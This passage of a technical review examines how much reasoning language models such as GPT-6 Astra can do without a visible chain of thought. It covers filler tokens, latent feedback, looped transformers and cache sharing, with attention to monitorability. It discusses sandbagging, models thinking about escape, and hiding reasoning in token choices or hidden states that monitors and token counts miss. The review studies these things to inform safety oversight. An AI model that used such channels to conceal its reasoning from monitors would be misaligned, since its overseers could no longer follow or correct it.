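Many of the tests were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Near-perfect scores don't show where a model starts to fail, and the suite has too few long tasks to show it either. The curve fitted to the real data is therefore very shallow. It puts Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours, with an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

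To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them.

| | Real benchmarks only | With ten invented benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness (b) | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Length of task completed half the time | 2.5 hours | 18.7 minutes |
| Length of task completed 80 percent of the time | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |
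| Predicted success on 96-hour tasks | 27% | 4% |

The last row follows from the formula and is a good reason to distrust the first fit, because it's hard to believe that Astra could do a quarter of all 96-hour tasks without writing out its reasoning. With the invented benchmarks, the interval runs from 8 minutes to an hour, and the researchers' guess is 15 to 40 minutes. Dropping the saturated benchmarks without adding invented ones gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because Astra did best on the dropped benchmarks.

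There are ten invented benchmarks only because there are ten saturated ones. The median estimate is 1.6 hours with a single invented benchmark of 32-hour tasks, and 13 minutes with twenty invented benchmarks whose task lengths start at one hour.

One critic objected that the upper end of the interval comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros. Judging by the real data, Astra might well complete about half of new tasks that take people two to four hours. In the critic's view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall with task length in the way the curve assumes, but any horizon would probably be above eight minutes. The researchers reply that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so there must be longer benchmarks on which it would score zero. That is surely true of longer sudokus, but a real set of longer tasks would also include harder versions of the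 tests that Astra has saturated, and nobody knows how it would do on those.

The 80 percent horizon is less sensitive to the invented data, moving only from 1 to 1.5 minutes, so it may be better to track until longer tests exist.

Comparing scores directly requires no curve. Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. It scored 77 percent on competition mathematics, compared with GPT-5.5's 39, and 55 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1. But it scored only 31 percent on sudoku and 15 percent on KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle, compared with 25 and 3 for GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports similarly uneven results on questions that require linking several facts. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but still did badly on some of these questions.

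Astra's horizon can be measured separately on sixteen benchmarks. It ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an agent's actions, a more than 600-fold difference that a single figure would not show.

### Getting a model to try

The result also depends on how researchers prompt the model. For Astra, they used a system prompt meant to elicit immediate recall, set reasoning effort to low, and found no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 answers. The test therefore still relies on a token count to confirm that the model wrote no reasoning.

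Sheffield and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure how much work a model does without writing it down. A model that fails without a chain of thought may be unable to solve the problem, or it may not use its full ability when it has to answer at once. Fine-tuning it on similar problems could bring out an ability it already has, but could also teach it a new one. If testers put in too little effort, they might miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Adding filler tokens to the prompt was enough to raise some of Astra's scores.

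Unlike NLS depth, a model's horizon is unknown until a company has trained the model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend measuring both. Astra is a good reason to do so, because its scores rose sharply even though OpenAI puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

People who discussed the Astra result disagreed about how much it matters for oversight. One argued that four minutes is long enough for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Repetition helps a model less, however, if it has to write down each conclusion before building on it. Another person thought that even an hour was too short to plan a long-term scheme or evade good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning. Neither person addressed how well a horizon measured on puzzles and exam questions carries over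 to scheming. The suite's two tests of strategic scheming may be more informative. Astra scored 92 percent on one and 85 percent on the other, compared with 68 and 36 percent for GPT-5.5.

### Horizons and layers

Gould and colleagues also compared the horizons of 35 open-weight models with their sizes. Doubling the horizon took 4.2 times as many parameters, or 1.3 times as many layers. For the reference model, that would mean 52 layers instead of 40.

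This is a trend across models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer only added layers. The two figures may largely describe the same growth, because at the rate Sheffield and colleagues found, a model with 4.2 times as many active parameters would be about 1.45 times as deep.

Extrapolating the trend can give very different answers depending on whether the calculation uses layers or parameters. GPT-5.5's horizon with written reasoning is roughly eight doublings above its horizon without it. One commentator calculated that about eight times as many layers would close a gap of that size, and that monitoring the chain of thought would then lose almost all its value. The commentator later decided that parameters were the better guide, and on that basis the model would need about 100,000 times as many. Applying the trend to models that run the same layers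 repeatedly means extrapolating even further beyond the data, because repetition adds depth without adding parameters.

### Deep-thinking tokens

A time horizon describes a model in general, so it can't show how much work the model did on a particular answer. Hidden states recorded during a run might show this. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use them to look for tokens where the model's prediction settles only in the last few layers.

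The logit lens converts the hidden state after each layer into a probability for every possible next token, as if that layer were the last. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how much these probabilities differ from the model's final ones, and is zero when the two are identical. The prediction settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. A token is a deep-thinking token if its prediction settles only in about the last 15 percent of layers, which means layer 34 or later in the reference model.

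In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while the results after an equals sign settled late. The answer, 13, settled earlier when the model had already written it.

Chen and colleagues calculated the share of deep-thinking tokens in each answer, the deep-thinking ratio, for eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions. For each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the answers into five groups by this ratio and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between the ratio and accuracy averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two combinations. The correlation between answer length and accuracy averaged −0.594.

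These figures are limited evidence. Averaging within groups hides most of the variation between individual answers. A correlation over five points must also reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only 12 of the 32 do. In a check on one model, lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 weakened the relationship.

Correlation with accuracy is a poor test of whether a metric measures effort. If a model writes more on hard questions and still gets many of them wrong, length will correlate negatively with accuracy even if it tracks effort perfectly. The ratio is also a share, not a total, so a 10,000-token answer can have the same ratio as a 1,000-token answer that took a tenth of the work.

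The ratio seems useful for choosing between answers. Chen and colleagues had a model start 48 answers to each question, calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, and finished only the half with the highest ratios. A majority vote among those matched or beat a vote among all 48 in each of eight comparisons, and used about half the tokens. On one set of problems, calculating the ratio from 50 tokens worked as well as calculating it from the whole answer, although a typical answer ran to thousands of tokens. Since the ratio is useful before the model has done most of the work, it probably reflects whether an answer has started well more than how much total computation it takes.

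Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, found that a similar test selects too many tokens to be informative by itself. They separately identified tokens whose hidden states carried unusually strong information about the correct answer. On average, 82 percent of these answer-related tokens were also deep-thinking tokens, which would be unremarkable if most tokens were deep-thinking tokens. The answer-related tokens made up only about 1 to 10 percent of all deep-thinking tokens. The test may select so many tokens partly because Yauw and colleagues require a prediction to stay settled through every later layer, whereas Chen and colleagues count the first time it comes close enough.

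### How many layers models use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how much of their depth models use by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measuring what changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction of the next token but had very little effect on later tokens. These layers seemed to refine the current prediction rather than compute results for later use. The model didn't shift work to later layers for harder mathematics problems or questions that required more steps.

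*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) also found that models used a similar share of their layers on easy and hard tasks. Training a model to write long chains of thought did not clearly change that share, which suggests that such models improve by writing more steps rather than by using more layers for each step.

The share depends heavily on the method. Hu and colleagues' three methods gave values from 69 to 97 percent for a 64-layer Qwen model. One method gave a smaller model an effective depth of 24 layers on competition problems and 1 on grade-school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports that a layer's apparent importance varies greatly with the evaluation metric.

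A low figure can also be an artefact of the design. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the totals after neighbouring layers resemble each other even when the layers do entirely different things. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define a score that equals the number of layers, L, if these totals are all unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. They prove that even if every layer's contribution were unrelated to the others, the score would be only:

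effective depth = 2L / (L + 1)

For 40 layers, the value is 1.95. In tests by Gahtan and colleagues, the larger models scored between 1.15 and 2.30 despite having 32 to 64 layers. The researchers warn against concluding that most of those layers were idle.

Other evidence also suggests that many layers do similar work. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that prediction error falls in inverse proportion to depth. They think this is probably because similar layers average out each other's errors instead of building on each other's results.

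But some models use more layers for harder problems. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories about families and asked how two people were related. The answer was always a single token, and questions were harder when they required combining more relationships. This is a cleaner test than averaging over every token of a long answer, where routine words can hide the difficult steps. In some of the larger models, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones.

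The effect was clearer after fine-tuning on the task, and strongest when the training didn't try to preserve the model's general language ability. Fine-tuning changed how the model used its layers, but not how many it had. Further training can therefore make a measurement of the depth a model uses out of date, while an upper bound calculated from its architecture still holds.

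## Where the measures part on filler tokens

Suppose someone adds 1,000 dots to the end of the seating question and asks the reference model for an immediate answer. If computation is measured in tokens, the dots count as 1,000 units. If it is measured in forward passes, the count is one, because the model reads the question and the dots together. Someone trying to follow the model's reasoning would count zero, because the dots contain no reasoning. Which count is closest depends on whether models do anything useful at positions without content, and the evidence on that has changed a lot since 2023.

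### From no effect to a large one

The first experiments with filler tokens found no gain in accuracy. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests and replaced its chain of thought with rows of ellipses of many lengths, up to that of the longest chain the model had written. Accuracy didn't rise at any length, and on two tests it fell slightly. A written chain of thought had added 15 points on algebra problems, so the extra positions alone could not explain that gain. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, got the same result with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

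Pfau and colleagues suspected that these tests used the wrong kind of problem. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters and 4 layers on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to decide whether the list contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

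A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. Attention compares positions two at a time, so checking every triple in a few layers is hard. Each filler dot can hold the sum of one pair. The next layer can then match that pair with a third string that completes the triple, and the answer position checks whether any dot has a match. On lists of 12, Pfau and colleagues measured 100 percent accuracy with filler and 66 percent without, which is close to guessing, even though the model without filler made five times as many passes through the training data.

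The small model learned this only when half of its training examples wrote out the pair sums, with no sum depending on another. A model trained on filler alone scored about 71 percent on lists of 14, no better than without filler. Examples in which each step depended on the previous one didn't teach the skill either. Most human reasoning has this step-by-step dependence, so a language model seemed unlikely to learn to use filler from ordinary text.

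Larger models have learned to use filler tokens without special training. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered questions that required linking three facts. Its accuracy rose from 18 to 34 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before the answer.

The effect varies a lot between models and tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. These are five of the models, with accuracy in percent before and after adding filler:

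| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The losses here are small enough to be due to chance, but some fillers can lower scores much more. Lists of animals or fruits cut the multiplication score of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, from about 91 percent to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers in the requested format.

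GPT-6 Astra's results show most clearly how the benefit grows with filler length. It scored 77.1 percent on competition mathematics without filler. Ten counting tokens added 2.1 points, 100 added 9.5, 500 added 12.4 and 1,000 added 11.6, so the first 100 tokens produced about three-quarters of the largest gain. Filler made no difference on tests that Astra already passed almost perfectly, such as looking up a chain of ten linked items. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten counting tokens lowered its score by 14.2 points and 100 lowered it by 10.4. Perhaps the numbers in the filler interfered with those in the answer, but nobody has tested that.

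### What the dots contain

Higher accuracy doesn't show what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models answered four kinds of question. The accuracy figures are again in percent, without filler and with it:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | atomic number of silicon plus 62 | 54 → 72 | not tested |
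| Sum of two facts | atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter in a recalled name | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The equations are the most interesting case because there is nothing to recall. The model has to compute every intermediate value from numbers in the prompt, while ignoring variables that don't matter. (Kimi K2 got easier equations, so the two models' scores on them aren't comparable.)

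Dots, numbers in order and letters in alphabetical order worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences did worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This fits the idea that the model uses the filler to work on the question, since each position can draw on earlier text but not later text.

The strongest evidence comes from copying parts of the KV cache between questions. Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as silicon plus 62 and carbon plus 62. They copied only the cache entries at the dots from the first question into the second, which should have changed nothing if the dots were empty. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second question's possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13 percent of cases. With 409 pairs of equation systems, it rose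 from 236th to 15th place and became the answer in 6 percent of cases.

The model's answer therefore depends on information at the dots that is specific to the question. The low rate of complete swaps suggests that the model also gets information in other ways, such as by attending directly to the question. For sums of two facts, separate groups of dots held the two numbers. Copying the 12 dots where the first number was easiest to read had 93 percent of the effect of copying all 53 filler positions.

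Brauer and colleagues also tried to read the intermediate values without knowing what they were. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers, subtracted each token's average score across questions, and added up what remained. They then gave a second language model the 50 highest-scoring tokens, but not the question, and had it guess what the first model had been computing. Its top two guesses contained the right values for 82 to 94 percent of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model. Without the second model, the values were among the two highest-scoring tokens 35 to 85 percent of the time.

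When Brauer and colleagues replaced the true values in DeepSeek V3's lists with random numbers, the judge's success on sums of two facts fell from 82 to 39 percent, so it wasn't simply making good guesses about chemistry. But the targets were easy to recover, since each was a number or name that the vocabulary can express, and neither model had an incentive to hide it. A plan or an intention might be much harder to recover.

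Some gains from filler may involve no hidden reasoning about the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from attending to anything before them, and filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples. Because those positions had no access to the question, the filler must have helped in some way other than computing something about it, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. They also tried to train the same model to use filler, but neither reinforcement learning nor imitation of examples produced a lasting benefit.

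### Width without depth

Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel. Each dot adds a list of 4,096 numbers that every layer of the reference model must transform. But no path from the question to the answer crosses more than 40 layers, however many dots there are.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and enough padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The number of padding tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input's length. Padding can't take the model beyond TC⁰ because it adds gates to the circuit's existing levels without adding more levels.

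To prove that padded models can reach all of TC⁰, Merrill and Sabharwal assign one padding token to each combination of values that the variables in a logical formula can take. For 3SUM there are three variables, one for each chosen string, so a list of 12 would need 12³, or 1,728, padding tokens. Each layer evaluates another part of the formula for all these combinations at once. (Pfau and colleagues' model gets by with fewer because each dot handles a pair.)

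The seating question would also suit this approach. A model could assign each of 5,040 dots a different arrangement, check at every dot whether the two enemies sit together, and count the dots where they don't. There is no evidence that any model does this, but nothing in the theory rules it out.

Running the layers repeatedly adds depth, which padding does not. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a padded transformer can also decide whether a route connects two towns on a map. Theorists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰.

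Theorems about transformers without padding depend heavily on how the model is idealized, including how wide it can grow. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) prove that without padding, narrow models with limited numerical precision can compute only some of the functions they can compute with it. Two-layer models in their experiments learned to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, but apparently only when they had padding. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find that with padding, the type of attention and the model's width have little effect on what a transformer can compute, although precision and depth still matter. Their result makes it more likely that the theory applies to real models, but the theory still can't predict how 1,000 dots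 will affect a model with 40 layers.

### A thousand dots in the reference model

If the dots are in the prompt, reading them takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs by the usual formula, the same as writing the baseline chain of thought. The model processes them in the same single pass it uses to read the question. The model's opaque serial depth stays at 3,080 gates because the depth formula assumes a full context of 4,096 tokens. If the formula used the actual number of tokens, the dots would raise the depth from 2,800 to 3,000 gates.

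If the model instead writes the dots itself, it makes about 1,000 passes in sequence, because each pass needs the token from the previous one. But that token is always a dot, so the software could supply all the dots in advance and the hidden states would be the same apart from rounding. The longest chain that carries any information is therefore still about one pass long.

Self-written filler helps some models. When Brauer and colleagues had Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 write its own filler before solving systems of equations, accuracy rose from 28.7 percent to 39.2 percent with 25 dots and to 45.8 percent with 25 counting tokens. These figures include only the 71 percent of attempts in which the model followed the format.

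| Measure | Dots in the prompt | Dots the model writes | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens before the answer | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | 16 trillion FLOPs | 16 trillion FLOPs | 16 trillion FLOPs |
| Forward passes | 1 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Longest chain that carries information | about 3,000 gates | about 3,000 gates | about 3 million gates |
| Opaque serial depth | 3,080 gates | 3,080 gates | 3,080 gates |
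| Samples | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output token count handles filler tokens worst. It leaves out dots in the prompt and counts dots the model writes the same as the tokens of a careful argument. Counting input tokens too would fix the first problem but not the second. A monitor couldn't solve the second problem by looking for rows of dots, because, as Pfau and colleagues point out, any text that takes little effort to produce could serve the same purpose, such as a repetition of the question. An ordinary chain of thought may therefore contain filler too, and a token count can't separate the filler from the reasoning.

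Total FLOPs correctly measure the work done on filler tokens, since the chips perform the extra arithmetic, but they are a poor measure of the benefit. Astra's second 500 counting tokens added about as much arithmetic as its first 500 but did not improve accuracy.

Counting forward passes correctly shows that dots in a prompt add no sequential steps, but it leaves out a fiftyfold increase in arithmetic, from 0.3 trillion FLOPs for the question alone to just over 16 trillion. When the model writes the dots itself, the count is too high and arbitrary. A small model could predict a row of dots perfectly, so speculative decoding with five guesses at a time would cut the large model's passes to about 170 without changing what it computed.

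Opaque serial depth measures sequential computation correctly in both cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat every written token as readable, and a dot is readable in the relevant sense because it passes no hidden information to the next step. This holds only if the model has no choice about what it writes. If it could choose between a dot and a comma, each token could carry one bit, and 13 tokens would be enough to write 5,040 in binary. The model would then be reasoning step by step in a code. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, the NLS depth would still be 3,080, although the unreadable chain could be hundreds of times longer.

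Depth also leaves out the width that filler adds. Sheffield and colleagues' second measure, the maximum FLOPs of any opaque system, includes it because the answer depends on hidden states at every dot. Together, the two measures describe filler well, since a question with filler involves about fifty times as much hidden arithmetic as the question alone but almost no extra depth.

Filler tokens don't change sample or verifier counts. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model might use filler to consider several candidate answers at once, because their training improved the chance of at least one success in eight attempts more than the chance of success in a single attempt. They have no direct evidence of this, and even if it were true, the sample count would still be one.

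Only tests of what a model can do without written reasoning show whether the filler helped. These tests need to include filler, because a no-CoT horizon measured without it will understate what a model like Astra can do without visible reasoning. They also need to use several kinds of filler, because results vary so much between kinds.

### How far filler could replace written steps

Most existing tests use problems too shallow to show where filler stops working. Brauer and colleagues' equations take four operations in sequence, which fit easily into DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers. Filler can make a model more reliable at such a chain without adding depth, and their logit-lens results suggest that this happens. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as without them, but spread over more positions. In written reasoning, each value appeared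 just before the model wrote it. But that comparison is an average over one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't treat it as proof that filler and written reasoning work differently.

A better experiment would vary width and depth separately. Researchers could describe a random network of logic gates in the prompt, ask a model for the network's output, and control the number of gates at each level and the number of levels. The same model would answer immediately, after 10 to 10,000 filler tokens, and after written reasoning of the same lengths. If filler adds only width, more of it should help with wider networks, but the number of levels the model can handle should soon stop rising. With longer written reasoning, that number should keep rising.

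Chains of equations would be less suitable because they have a parallel shortcut. A model could solve a chain of 64 linear equations in six rounds, rather than 64 steps, by combining neighbouring equations in pairs and then repeatedly pairing the results. Filler could provide the space to do this. Success would show that filler can replace many written steps when a shortcut exists, which matters for monitoring, but it would not show that filler adds depth. Theorists know of no such shortcut for logic networks in general.

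The experiment would need to include Baherwani and colleagues' attention block, to identify gains that don't come from working on the question. It should also include models trained on parallel solutions. Pfau and colleagues' model couldn't use filler until it had seen such solutions, so without that training a failure might only mean that the model had never learned to use filler. Repeating the experiment with models of different depths would show whether the limit on levels changes with the number of layers, as the theory implies. If the limit kept changing with the amount of filler instead, the most likely explanation would be a parallel shortcut that theorists had missed, and low serial depth would be weaker evidence that a model has to write out long reasoning.

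## Where the measures part on latent reasoning

Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, while latent reasoning lets it do more steps in sequence. Latent reasoning does this by feeding results from the top of the network back to the bottom without first turning them into text. Some designs reduce the token count to zero, while others produce normal-looking text and change only the depth of the computation behind it.

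### Hidden states as input

COCONUT, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, is the simplest design. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input for some number of steps before it returns to text. In the reference model, that state is 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, compared with at most 17 for a token, so each step can pass much more of an unfinished calculation to the next.

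Suppose the reference model works on the seating question for 100 latent steps and then writes "3,600". Each step runs all 40 layers once and takes about 16 billion FLOPs, so the total is 1.6 × 10¹² FLOPs, the same as for 100 written tokens. The number of reasoning tokens is zero. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, the opaque serial depth (the longest stretch without a readable step) is now the depth of one pass times the number of latent steps. Here that is 3,080 × 100 = 308,000 gates.

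The pass count would be 100 if the software logs every run of the network, but zero if it logs only the runs that emit a token. Tests of ability without written reasoning would capture whatever the hidden steps achieve, provided that testers allow as many steps as the model normally takes. The researchers who tested Astra confirmed that it wasn't reasoning in text by looking for reasoning tokens, but that check would not detect the hidden steps here.

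### Looped transformers

A looped transformer still produces a token after every forward pass but does more computation before each one. In Geiping and colleagues' 2025 design, a few layers run once at the start, a middle block runs repeatedly, and a few more layers run once at the end. The model can write a chain of thought as usual.

If the reference model ran its whole stack eight times per token, each token would take about 128 billion FLOPs instead of 16 billion, and the opaque depth would be 8 × 3,080 = 24,640 gates. The token count wouldn't change, nor would the pass count if the log counted all eight loops as one pass. The model would still have 8 billion parameters, so estimating its arithmetic as twice the parameter count would give a figure eight times too low. If only the middle 32 layers looped and the four layers on either side ran once, each token would go through 264 layers,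 with 6.6 times the usual arithmetic and an opaque depth of about 20,300 gates.

| | 100 written tokens | 100 fed-back states | 100 written tokens, eight loops each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 1.6 trillion FLOPs | 1.6 trillion FLOPs | 13 trillion FLOPs |
| Logged forward passes | 100 | 100 or 0 | 100 |
| Whole chain of steps | 308,000 gates | 308,000 gates | 2.5 million gates |
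| Opaque serial depth | 3,080 gates | 308,000 gates | 24,640 gates |
| Samples | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FLOPs and opaque depth rank the two latent designs in opposite orders. The looped model does eight times as much arithmetic, but the fed-back states have 12.5 times the opaque depth. The looped model therefore costs more in chips, but it is much better for someone trying to follow the reasoning, because it produces a token every 24,640 gates however long the answer gets.

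The practical number of loops is uncertain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from September 2026, quotes an AI-written summary of the research, and the post's author had not read most of the papers it covers. According to that summary, Geiping and colleagues' model has 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and can run with 64. A later model called Ouro uses four loops. Loopie, the largest looped model to date, has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active, and uses only two loops. Some small models got worse with more loops, and one with 318 million parameters degraded between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. These results suggest that a few loops are currently the efficient choice, but three models are weak evidence of a trend.

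### Sharing a cache between loops

The depth of 24,640 assumes that each loop keeps its own entries in the KV cache. Each loop for a new token can then read only what the same loop computed for earlier tokens. Keeping entries for all eight loops takes eight times the memory of keeping one set, and Geiping and colleagues also proposed a way to share the cache between loops.

Sharing cache space between loops can remove the limit on depth. Suppose the cache has room for only four loops, so the fifth overwrites the first, the sixth overwrites the second, and so on. When the model starts on its next token, the first loop reads entries that the fifth loop computed for the previous token. The new token's fifth loop overwrites those entries, and the token after that starts from the new ones. Each new token therefore lengthens the hidden path by about four loops, or 12,320 gates. After 1,000 tokens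 the path is about 12 million gates long, although the model never ran more than eight loops for any token. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this variant's depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

A limit on loops per token is therefore not enough to limit hidden reasoning. Someone checking the limit would also have to know which loops can read which cache entries.

### A hidden channel beside the text

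Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, get a similar effect without any loops. Their model writes ordinary tokens, but it also combines each token with the top-layer hidden state that produced it, and the combination becomes the next input:

next input = (W_H × hidden state) ⊙ σ(W_G × token embedding)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and the token embedding is the list of numbers representing the token. σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. For the reference model, the two matrices would add 67 million FLOPs per token, an increase of 0.4 percent.

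This design greatly increases opaque depth but leaves the other measures almost unchanged. A 1,000-token answer still takes the same number of tokens, passes and samples, and almost the same FLOPs. The whole chain of steps is still about 3 million gates long, and Wang and colleagues stress that decoding becomes no deeper overall. But a path now runs the length of that chain without going through text, so under Redwood's rule the opaque depth rises from 3,080 gates to about 3 million.

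Training such a model is awkward because developers normally process all the positions in a text at once, while feedback has to move through them one by one. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback by running the network over the whole text several times. After an ordinary first pass, each later pass shifts the previous pass's hidden states one position to the right and combines them with the tokens. In one schedule, 75 percent of training batches used one pass, 22 percent used two and 3 percent used three, which took 1.28 times the usual computation. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable when feedback ran for longer than it had in training.

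Feedback improved accuracy moderately. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the strongest model solved 68.1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with feedback switched off, 70.7 percent with it on, and 73.1 percent when it also read the prompt a second time. A standard model trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1 percent. Before instruction tuning, feedback often shortened the written reasoning as well, which is consistent with some of the reasoning having moved into the hidden channel. The shortening was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples spelled out every step.

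These models may use far less depth than is available to them. Wang and colleagues took four answers averaging 420 tokens and tried to rebuild the KV cache from the text alone. Three passes over the text, each processing all positions in parallel, were enough to predict the same most likely next token at 99.88 percent of positions, and the remaining errors in the cache were close to ordinary rounding differences. For the reference model, three passes would be 9,240 gates deep, while the path through 420 tokens could be 1.3 million. Since Redwood's definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives materially the same outputs, the lower number may be closer to the truth for these models. It might not hold for others, because training here never ran more than three passes and so gave the models little chance to learn longer hidden chains. Wang and colleagues don't know why three passes suffice.

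Two papers from November 2026 develop the idea further. *Attention Latent Feedback* passes back results from inside individual layers as well as the final state. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* adds the transformed hidden state to the next token's embedding. Generating a token with this second method takes the same compute as in a standard transformer, but reading a prompt takes additional passes. For a 1,000-token prompt, each extra pass would add about 16 trillion FLOPs to the reference model's total, and a log that recorded prefill as a single pass would leave that compute out.

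### Memories and messages

Hidden states can also outlast a single answer. Many AI agents keep text notes that they read in later sessions. If an agent instead stored hidden states and fed them into its first layer in the next session, the opaque path would continue across sessions. Fifty sessions of the reference model, each building on the memory from the one before, could form a path of 50 × 3,080 = 154,000 gates. Measuring each session separately would give 3,080 every time. Sheffield and colleagues consider this less worrying than COCONUT because the loop runs on a longer timescale, but they still count the whole chain.

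When agents exchange hidden states, the exchange may add hardly any depth. When one model passed its KV cache to another in Chen and colleagues' experiments, an adapter connected each layer of the receiving model to a layer at about the same relative position in the sending model. The longest path runs through part of the sender and finishes in the receiver, so it is only slightly longer than one forward pass.

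A model can still pass a great deal of information to another through its cache. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter model sent its cache to a copy of itself that could also read the question. The receiver solved 88.3 percent of school mathematics problems with only 10 of the cache's 288 parts, compared with 91.7 percent with all of them. When the receiver couldn't read the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts, so the cache must have been carrying the question itself. With trained adapters between different Qwen models, receivers that hadn't seen the question did better with a cache than with a written message in at least 33 of 36 comparisons.

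Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents sharing parts of a cache could communicate in worrying ways with only a small increase in depth. The FLOP total for the largest opaque system is more useful than depth here, because it rises with every agent connected this way.

### Blends of tokens

A milder form of latent reasoning replaces a single token with a blend of several. Suppose 3,600 and 4,320 are each one token, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. Ordinary decoding picks one. With soft tokens, the next input is 60 percent of the embedding for 3,600 plus 40 percent of the embedding for 4,320, so both answers can influence the model's next step.

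After 100 such steps, Sheffield and colleagues would put the opaque depth at 308,000 gates, because the model's training on text included no blended embeddings. Google DeepMind's researchers would be willing to count the blends as readable if training had not changed, which would put the depth of the same computation at 3,080 gates.

DiffusionGemma passes blends like these between denoising steps, along with a draft made of tokens. Its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of its sibling Gemma 4 if the blends count as readable and 28.6 times if they don't. The higher figure assumes 48 denoising steps. With the usual 12 to 16, it would be about seven to ten times, which still leaves a large gap. FLOP totals and pass logs can't be used to decide which figure is right, because they are the same either way.

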